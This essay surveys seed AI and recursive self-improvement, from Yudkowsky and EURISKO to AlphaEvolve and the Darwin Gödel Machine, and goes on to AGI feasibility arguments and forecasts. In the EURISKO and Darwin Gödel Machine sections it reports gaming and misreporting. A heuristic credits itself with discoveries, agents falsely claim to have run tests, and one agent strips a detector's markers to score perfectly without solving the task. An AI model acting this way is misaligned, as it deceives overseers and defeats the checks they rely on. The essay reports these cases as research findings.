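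He was describing advantages that minds in general could have, and LLMs have some of them. Developers can copy a model exactly and run it on more chips. But access to its own parts is much less useful to an LLM than he supposed, because training produces billions of unlabeled numbers. An agent that read its own weights would be like a person who had a complete list of her synapses but didn't know which ones to change.

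### How a weak mind could help to build itself

Using an AI's intelligence to build the AI is obviously circular, and Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers would first have to get all the subsystems working together. After that, even a feeble mind could be useful, because it never gets bored. He compared it to an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A compiler can work over every line of a program, which no human programmer would want to do, and it needs no information about what the program is for. A young AI might work through slightly larger parts of itself just as tirelessly. For example, the programmers might ask it to reduce the time it takes to retrieve a memory, and it could try one storage scheme after another.

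He expected the AI's understanding of itself to grow in stages. At the lowest stage, it rewrites code without changing the method, as a compiler does. Later, it can recognise that two quite different pieces of code do the same job. Later still, it can connect a piece of code with a simple measure of mental usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, so it can invent and test replacements. At the highest stage he described, it has an idea of what intelligence is, knows how its own thinking contributes to it, and can trace that thinking down to the source code. It could invent a new kind of mental process and fit it in with the rest only at this stage.

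Yudkowsky applied his four grades of fit to this self-knowledge. He imagined an AI called Aisa that can detect when it uses a particular rule of thumb. If it notices that the rule usually helps with a certain kind of problem, it can predict its own performance. If it then gives the rule more computing power on those problems, it acts on its model of itself. He argued that the name "Aisa" would then mean something to the AI, unlike the label G0025 in a semantic network.

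An AI that improved its own design could become better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky called this a strongly self-improving process. He called the growth of human knowledge weakly self-improving, because knowledge has grown ever faster while the brains that produce it have stayed nearly the same. He did not think strong self-improvement guaranteed rapid growth, since the AI would be a very weak designer at first and the programmers would do almost all the work.

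He also weakened his case by conceding that self-improvement might, in theory, take off without general intelligence, since evolution had produced humans without having any itself. He preferred not to try this, partly because he saw no way to give such a system human moral concerns.

### EURISKO

His main precedent was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 as a successor to AM. AM explored mathematics by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. For instance, its definition of a "set of sets" was a test for whether something is a set whose members are all sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" in this test to get a more general concept, then look for examples of it.

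In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained why AM's method had worked so well. Useful mathematical ideas tend to have short definitions in Lisp, so an almost blind change to one definition often produces another useful idea. AM was really exploring small Lisp programs. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, changes to them became much less fruitful. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

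Lenat thought AM had stalled because it couldn't discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the new subjects it opened up. In EURISKO he therefore stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so that one heuristic could modify another. Lenat and Brown acknowledged in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this proved much harder than Lenat had expected. The "if" and "then" parts of a heuristic could each run to more than a page of code, and almost any change made them useless. Over six years, Lenat divided these parts into many labelled slots, such as one for a quick test of relevance and another for what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. EURISKO could now use a slot's label to determine what sort of code belonged there and how long it should take to run, and many of its changes began to make sense.

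One heuristic, for example, applied only when several conditions held. EURISKO tried to generalise it by replacing "and" with "or". The new version passed its quick test of relevance far more often, but it was no more often truly relevant, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and it recorded how each one performed. One rule that lasted was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

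EURISKO's best-known success was in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten possible values each, which allowed about 10^50 designs. Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 huge ships with one enormous gun each. After many simulated battles, EURISKO settled on 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost 15 ships and the enemy lost five, which left 81 against 15. After five exchanges, the enemy had no ships left. EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, and another of its fleets won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

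Much of this success came from loopholes in the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the crew fell to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough crew to run them. Lenat said its discoveries had little to do with real naval design. He had also reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of computing, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%.

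### Where EURISKO stalled

EURISKO did worse in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and Lenat later agreed. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already made the easy discoveries, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

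Lenat's EURISKO could edit its own control program, which decided what to work on next. Lenat had hoped that it would improve this program, but its changes always introduced bugs. He blamed EURISKO's poor understanding of programming and of how learning works.

A different problem arose with a heuristic called H59, which quickly reached almost the highest possible score for usefulness. Lenat was excited until he discovered that whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics had access to all the code, they could also have changed any safeguard he added, so he finally had to put a small amount of code where EURISKO couldn't modify it.

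EURISKO is fairly good evidence that self-modification works better when a program has information about what its parts are for. But most of that information came from Lenat, and where he hadn't supplied enough, the program did not infer what was missing.

### Proving that a change will help

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would avoid harmful changes to itself by making only changes it had first proved helpful. The machine runs two programs in parallel. One acts in the world and tries to earn reward. The other searches for new code and a proof that switching to this code now will bring more expected reward than continuing the search. Its proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, all its current code, its environment and how it values outcomes. When it finds such code and a proof, the machine switches. The new code may replace any part of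 the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

Comparing each rewrite with continuing the search keeps the machine from accepting a small improvement when it could expect a larger one. Suppose one rewrite would raise its expected reward from 100 to 110 but prevent any further changes, and the machine could expect to find another worth 130 if it searched a little longer. Switching now would be worse than continuing to search, so the machine can't prove that it is better. Schmidhuber could therefore show that every switch the machine makes is the best choice available, provided its axioms are true.

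Such proofs are possible for some changes. For example, a short argument shows that the iterative Fibonacci program gives the same numbers as the recursive one in fewer steps. Most improvements to a mind are harder to prove. Whether an AI should read more widely before it answers depends on what people will ask and what the books contain, and the machine can't prove anything useful about this unless its axioms already describe both. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine may have to pass over changes that would help.

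Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in 2013. If the new version will also act on proofs, the old version must establish that whatever the new one proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system can't do this in general for its own reasoning. The obvious workaround is for each version to reason from weaker axioms than the last, but this makes the system's reasoning less powerful when the goal is to improve it.

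Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classed the Gödel machine as a variant of brute-force search through possible programs, and judged that method infeasible in practice. A working Gödel machine wouldn't need a theory of cognition. It would have a complete description of its own code, but it could find a useful change and prove that it helps without knowing what a memory or a concept is.

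### Testing whether a change has helped

The alternative is to make a change and see what happens. AlphaEvolve, presented by Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind in May 2025, works this way. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve picks a promising version from its collection and shows it to an LLM, along with others that have scored well. The LLM suggests an edit, the evaluator scores the result, and good versions join the collection for later rounds.

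AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. Another of its programs recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power by scheduling jobs better. It also sped up an operation used in training Gemini, Google's LLM, by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this was a case of an AI helping to produce its successor, but the gain was small. People had chosen the target and the measure, and AlphaEvolve did not alter Gemini's weights or the evaluators.

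The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), applies a similar method to a coding agent's own code. The agent consists of an LLM and a program that gives it tools, such as one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, preferring those with high scores and few descendants. An LLM examines a record of what the agent got wrong and suggests an improvement, which the agent uses to rewrite its own program. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

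After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on one set of real software problems had risen from 20% to 50%. The agent had acquired better editing tools, and it made several attempts at a problem and chose among them. When the researchers always had the original agent make the modifications, the score reached only about 39%, which suggests that the agents had become somewhat better at improving agents. When the researchers kept only the latest version instead of an archive, the score reached about 23%. So some of the successful agents descended from versions that had not looked promising.

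The LLM's weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same throughout, so the system learned only how to get more out of one fixed model. The researchers also saw a new form of H59's trick. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't. When the researchers set the system to reduce these false claims, one agent removed the markers that their detector relied on and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

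Trial and error thus removes most of the need for self-understanding, as Yudkowsky's remark about evolution implied. But it makes the quality of the test much more important, because the system cannot distinguish a real improvement from a change that passes the test without improving it.

### How much does each improvement return?

A system can improve itself and still not get far. Suppose programmers make one unit of improvement, and this enables the AI to add *r* units by itself. Those enable it to add another *r*², then *r*³, and so on. If *r* stays constant and is less than 1, the total is

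1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2, so the AI doubles what the programmers achieved. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10, and if it is 0.99, the total is 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A small increase in *r* adds far more to the total when *r* is close to 1 than when it is low.

Yampolskiy's example, an optimising compiler that works on its own code, has a low *r*. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and the gains soon vanish. Here *r* is 0.15, and the series adds up to about 23.5%.

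J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined the view that all self-improving programs must stall in this way, which its supporters call the "bootstrap fallacy". He agreed that every attempt so far had stalled, including AM and EURISKO, which he thought had come closest to the right kind of learning. Animals also reach a ceiling, since chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. He treated speed as a separate question. If hardware improved a thousandfold in ten years, an AI of human ability could read a book with full comprehension in one second, but it might still be unable to make itself cleverer.

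Hall nonetheless concluded that unlimited improvement is possible, because science has achieved it. An individual scientist has a limited memory, grows old, and may cling to a bad theory, but other scientists try other approaches, and Hall saw no upper bound on what they can learn together. He suspected that an average person falls just short of the ability needed for this. Unlimited feedback would therefore require a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist. Hall gives no formula, but in the terms above, *r* would be below 1 for most single minds and could reach 1 for a good research community.

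This is plausible, though science's progress so far doesn't prove that it will never stop. Hall was wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. But programming is among the things LLMs do best, and it is the skill a self-improving program needs most.

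In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared the question to one about the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, plays the same role as *r*. While *k* was below 1, the number of neutrons rose each time the team pulled a control rod partway out, then levelled off. When *k* reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

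The delay between rounds mattered as much as *k*. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of other atoms, and the chain reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by 10% a round needs just over seven rounds to double. Doubling takes about two and a half years if each round requires four months to train a new model, but about a week if the AI can rewrite itself in a day.

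Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI, though he did not claim they were the only ones. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because each further gain requires exponentially more work. If the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work, a million units of work produce a gain of 6, and adding those 6 units to the work raises the gain to only 6.000003. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1 and the delays are short, because the AI can rewrite its software and buy computing time without waiting for new chip factories.

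Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion more likely, partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This counts against the idea that intelligence becomes exponentially harder to increase, at least up to the human level. But it is weak evidence about higher levels, and engineers may face different difficulties from those evolution faced. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood minds well enough to calculate *k* as Fermi had.

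The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months of research, and each doubling makes the AI do research twice as fast. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes 6.75. An endless series of these doublings would take only 48 months in total, so by then progress must have hit some limit this calculation ignores. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the AI keeps improving. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

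### AI's share of AI research in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic said in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

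All these figures come from the companies themselves, and both have an interest in seeming far advanced. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. But both companies have also published less flattering results. Anthropic, for example, has said it has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

A company can hand most of its programming to AI without doubling its pace of research. Suppose programming takes 40% of a research team's time and other work takes 60%. If AI makes programming five times as fast, programming takes 8% of the original time and the whole project takes 68%, so the team works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the team would be only about 1.7 times as fast. The other work may include choosing questions, interpreting results and waiting for experiments to run, and extra programmers don't make a training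 run finish sooner.

A doubled pace of research wouldn't establish the value of *r* either, because it could be a single gain, after which research continued at a steady higher speed. Estimating *r* requires knowing how much of each improvement in the models came from earlier models, and how much further improvement it led to. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure either of these.

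An outside test suggests that choosing and interpreting are still difficult for AI. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be especially strict about work on their own subject. But the result fits the view that AI has taken over the execution of research faster than the judgment it requires.

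### Is this a seed AI?

Claude is not a seed AI by the stricter definitions. One requires the AI to improve itself without human intervention, and another requires it to understand its own source code. Claude works on the programs, data and experiments that produce the next Claude, but people decide what to try and whether to use the result. Training also gives the next model a separate set of weights, which the old model can't interpret any better than its makers can.

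Yampolskiy's term "indirect" recursive improvement fits better. He used it for people and AI programs working together on better AI, although he doubted that this counted as self-improvement while the scientists themselves stayed the same. The whole company, with its researchers, models and computers, is what improves itself. This is close to the company Hanson imagined, which uses its tools to improve its tools.

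Judging by the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, the present arrangement also seems to fall between two consecutive stages in Yudkowsky's 2002 account. In the first, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work, but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the second, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to get this far by understanding more and more of its own design. Claude and its makers have reached this point mostly by testing each change, and neither can yet explain most of what the training produces.

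## Does the missing theory put artificial general intelligence out of reach?

If builders need a theory of cognition before they can build a general intelligence, the fact that companies can't explain their own models is a reason to expect them to fail. The other two claims imply less. If the component claim is true, a system without lasting memory, for example, may never be generally intelligent, but the memory could come from design, training or luck. If only the explanation claim is true, people could build an AGI without being able to predict its behaviour, which is a reason to worry about AGI rather than to doubt that it can be built. Several sceptics think the obstacle is more serious, and one group says it has a mathematical proof.

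### A proof that learning a mind takes too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can create human-like or human-level intelligence by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't doubt that a suitable program could exist. They argue that finding it is *intractable*, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that it soon exceeds what any computer could do.

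They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real company does. She has as many examples as she wants of what people do in different situations, with no errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited length that responds to new situations as a person might.

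The standard is deliberately very low. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in a given situation. A program that chooses at random succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that does slightly better. The required margin can even shrink as situations become more complex, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. If a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, a margin of one in a million might be enough.

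The proof connects this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives as many pairs as she likes, each consisting of a string of bits and a one-bit answer. She is promised that either a short, fast program gives the right answer every time or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and she has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

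Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. She treats each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour, and lets the method learn from the pairs.
2. She tests the resulting program on new pairs. Out of 10,000, a program that guesses will get about 5,000 right and will very rarely get more than 5,200. A smaller advantage takes more pairs to detect.
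3. She repeats both steps many times and keeps the program that does best.
4. If this program clearly beats guessing, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, she answers that none does.

Her answer would almost always be right. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that at least beats chance, and if none exists, no program does better than chance. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

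They conclude from this that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human only in undemanding tests and goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. Building the mind's parts separately won't help, they argue, because anyone who could quickly build the parts and join them together would have a fast way to build the whole. They don't offer a theory of cognition as a shortcut either, since they think explaining minds is as impossible to automate as creating them.

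### Is human behaviour hard enough to learn?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr Ingenia's examples as coming from human behaviour, but their proof allows any source that a computer can sample quickly, and the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance need have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might still fail on those pairs, which would make the answer in step 4 wrong. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists had known in broad terms since the 1980s.

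Some patterns do seem unlearnable. A cryptographic hash function, which computers use to protect passwords, scrambles its input so thoroughly that seeing many examples is no practical help in predicting the next output. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly put words in an order that others can follow. To complete the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn despite this structure.

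Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument leads to a false conclusion in a simpler case. One could replace "human behaviour" in the proof with a rule that calls an image bright if its average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, and every step would stay the same. But a program can easily learn this rule from examples, however large the images are.

A defender could answer that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including a hash function, so at least some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that such behaviour may be much easier to learn from if the data include the steps people write down. If the data leave out something essential, the problem becomes artificial. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person enciphers with a secret random key, but we wouldn't consider someone unintelligent for failing to do so.

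He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour could still be too hard to learn, but proving that would require an exact mathematical description of it, which nobody has. The proof would also have to account for a learner's built-in biases, which can make a particular kind of pattern easy to learn. The journal that published the original proof later published his reply.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues from evolution that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, the appearance of people was an extremely unlikely accident. Intractability results such as Hirahara's depend on assumptions like P ≠ NP, the widely accepted but unproven claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Guerzhoy considers it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident.

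A less drastic reply seems possible, because evolution produced general intelligence by keeping whatever reproduced, without having to imitate anyone. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution therefore solved a different problem from Dr Ingenia's. But an AI company could say the same of itself, since an AGI need not behave like a person to do what people can do.

Even a valid proof of intractability might have little practical effect. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, argues that such results are mainly about fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, so they don't show what an AI can do in practice. For example, the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, is intractable in general, yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 places. Van Rooij and colleagues think human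 situations are complex enough for intractability to matter, but the theorem doesn't specify how large a problem must be before learning becomes impractical.

### The work that people still do

Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues without relying on a theorem that present models carry an "anthropogenic debt", because people have already done the difficult parts of what the models seem to do. He lists 17 human contributions to an LLM's success, including the training data, the arrangement of layers, the choice of problems and the prompt. He credits the machine with one contribution, adjusting the weights. He compares such a model to a runner who drives nearly all of a marathon and walks across the finishing line.

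One of Roitblat's examples is a 2024 study in which an LLM working alone diagnosed patients better than doctors who could consult it. The researchers had spent a long time improving the prompt for the LLM, while the doctors, who had no training in writing prompts, wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat thinks the study mostly compared prompts.

He defines AGI as a model that can solve the full range of problems people can solve. Many of these are *ill-structured*, Herbert Simon's term for problems with no fixed set of moves and no clear test of success. For instance, before Venice installed flood barriers at the entrances to its lagoon, someone had to decide whether they would protect the city better than raising it would. People usually turn such a question into a simpler one with a definite answer and give only that to the computer, but a general intelligence would have to simplify the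 question itself.

Roitblat thinks *insight problems* are also beyond present models. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try every arrangement, but it is much easier to notice that every domino covers one black square and one white one, while the two missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. An LLM can repeat this solution because people have published it, but Roitblat predicted that LLMs would be unable to solve insight problems that nobody had solved before.

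That prediction now looks wrong. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), amateur researcher Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. ChatGPT supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked it. People still did some of the work on Roitblat's list, since someone else had stated the problem and Price had chosen it. But Roitblat counts the solution to the domino puzzle as an insight even though people stated that problem too.

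Roitblat's broader complaint is harder to dismiss. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research paper but couldn't produce results that its authors accepted. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence against the complaint, because players have to work out the goal. But every game has a definite way to win, which real problems often lack.

His list is also a poor measure of how general a system is. People don't choose how their neurons connect or how their brains learn, and most get their language, textbooks and school problems from others. By Roitblat's count, evolution and teachers would deserve most of the credit for human intelligence. A better measure is whether a system can handle new kinds of problems once others have made it and taught it. "Adjusting the weights" is one item only because it is described so briefly, since it includes everything the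 model learned, such as the workspace that researchers found in Claude.

Roitblat says researchers have many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it. He thinks such a theory must explain how a mind finds a useful way to represent a problem, and he admits he doesn't have one. He doesn't think AGI is impossible, but he thinks it needs discoveries that nobody can schedule. But the inventors of backpropagation, one of his own examples of a past insight, didn't need a theory of the mind, and the next discovery might not require one either.

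### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun thinks LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate model of how the world works, so his own design has a separate world model. He still called LLMs "not a viable path" in September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported in "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence".

One of his arguments compares the amount of data that children and LLMs receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child's brain has received about 115 trillion bytes through sight alone. An LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, has received a similar amount, 90 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person half a million years to read.

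But byte count is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Much of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment earlier. People born blind develop general intelligence without any visual input, although they have touch and hearing. Developers now train many models on images as well as text.

LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate as an LLM writes. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, a 100-token answer will be right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. If this were accurate, models couldn't produce long proofs or programs. The calculation holds only if a model never corrects its errors, but models trained to reason at length often do.

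Guerzhoy's 2026 paper makes LeCun's central claim more precise. A large enough neural network could in principle contain a world model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text. Guerzhoy groups this claim with the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, since both are about what a system can learn from a feasible amount of data. LLMs learn some facts about the world's structure, such as where places are, but this doesn't show that they learn enough to plan well in unfamiliar surroundings.

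If LeCun is right, AGI needs a different design, but it isn't out of reach. He proposes that people choose a few parts and let training fill them in, which is much less than the knowledge claim requires. His argument is closer to the component claim, with a world model as the necessary part.

### A score out of 100

If present systems fail because they lack a part, testing abilities separately should help find it. In "A Definition of AGI" (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100.

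| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

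The models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they couldn't reliably learn something in one conversation and remember it in a later one. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded very long context windows and searches of outside documents as workarounds for this gap, not solutions. Both models also lost six of the ten points for retrieval because they made things up.

The total can hide a gap like this. Suppose one system scores 9 for every ability, and another scores 10 for nine abilities and 0 for storing memories. Both get 90. If a small firm employed them as bookkeepers and explained each client's habits on Monday, the first would remember most of it on Tuesday and the second would have to hear it all again. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warned that a system with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia.

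Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give the first system 9 and the second 0, which reflects the problem better. But if the second system's memory score increased from 0 to 1, its result would rise to 7.9, although it would still forget almost everything. Looking at all ten scores is safer.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose reporting a profile of this kind. One co-author is Shane Legg, whose universal score for agents makes no reference to faculties. The profile covers ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses.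 The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

Testers would first give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones, and have an independent body check the results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier measures for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking good comparisons with people.

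They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some tasks that most people can do. A system above the human median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, but most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. The true figure is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it must still be well below half.

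The framework measures only what a system can do. Roitblat objects to all tests of this sort because a correct answer may come from general intelligence, from a trick that suits the test, or from having seen the answer before. Unpublished tasks make the last possibility much less likely, and varied tasks make a single trick less useful. His objection still matters if we want to know how the system will do on problems unlike those in the test. But someone who only wants to know whether AGI is feasible can judge by a system's performance, without a theory of how it works.

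DeepMind's paper doesn't score any real systems, and its three sample profiles are hypothetical. According to the paper, the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps. The GPT-5 scores are more than a year old and don't describe the best models of late 2026, which are much better at mathematics and long tasks.

Memory is harder to judge, partly because the two methods count different things. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, it relied heavily on notes and summaries of its earlier moves. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat these as another way around the lack of long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so they would credit it with whatever the notes helped it remember. They acknowledge that this has an awkward result, because a model then seems to become more intelligent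 when it is given better software, much as a person might with a calculator.

### When do experts expect AGI?

Many AI researchers doubt that present methods are enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report it published in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It isn't clear what they counted as scaling up, and some might have considered rewarding LLMs for solving problems step by step, which was still fairly new, a different approach. Respondents could also expect AGI to need new methods and still expect it soon.

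In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive. Its definition was demanding, requiring an AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute reported in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

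In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected much earlier dates, but for different milestones. Their median forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. This milestone requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous pronouns, and explore an old video game. Their median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. This requires a harder conversation test, broad knowledge, programming and the ability to direct a robot that assembles a model car. A system could meet all these requirements and still be worse than the best tenth of accountants or lawyers at their jobs.

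Small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts a lot. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the answers can't both be good estimates.

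The experts may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But high benchmark scores don't always lead to equally good work in a job, so the later dates could still be right.

Some people who have built these systems disagree just as widely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models still couldn't learn continually. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated about a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark's company has an interest in seeming close to this goal, and Karpathy was predicting something broader. But the AI Clark describes would be very close to a seed AI, and at the present rate it would probably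 arrive before anyone had a theory of cognition.
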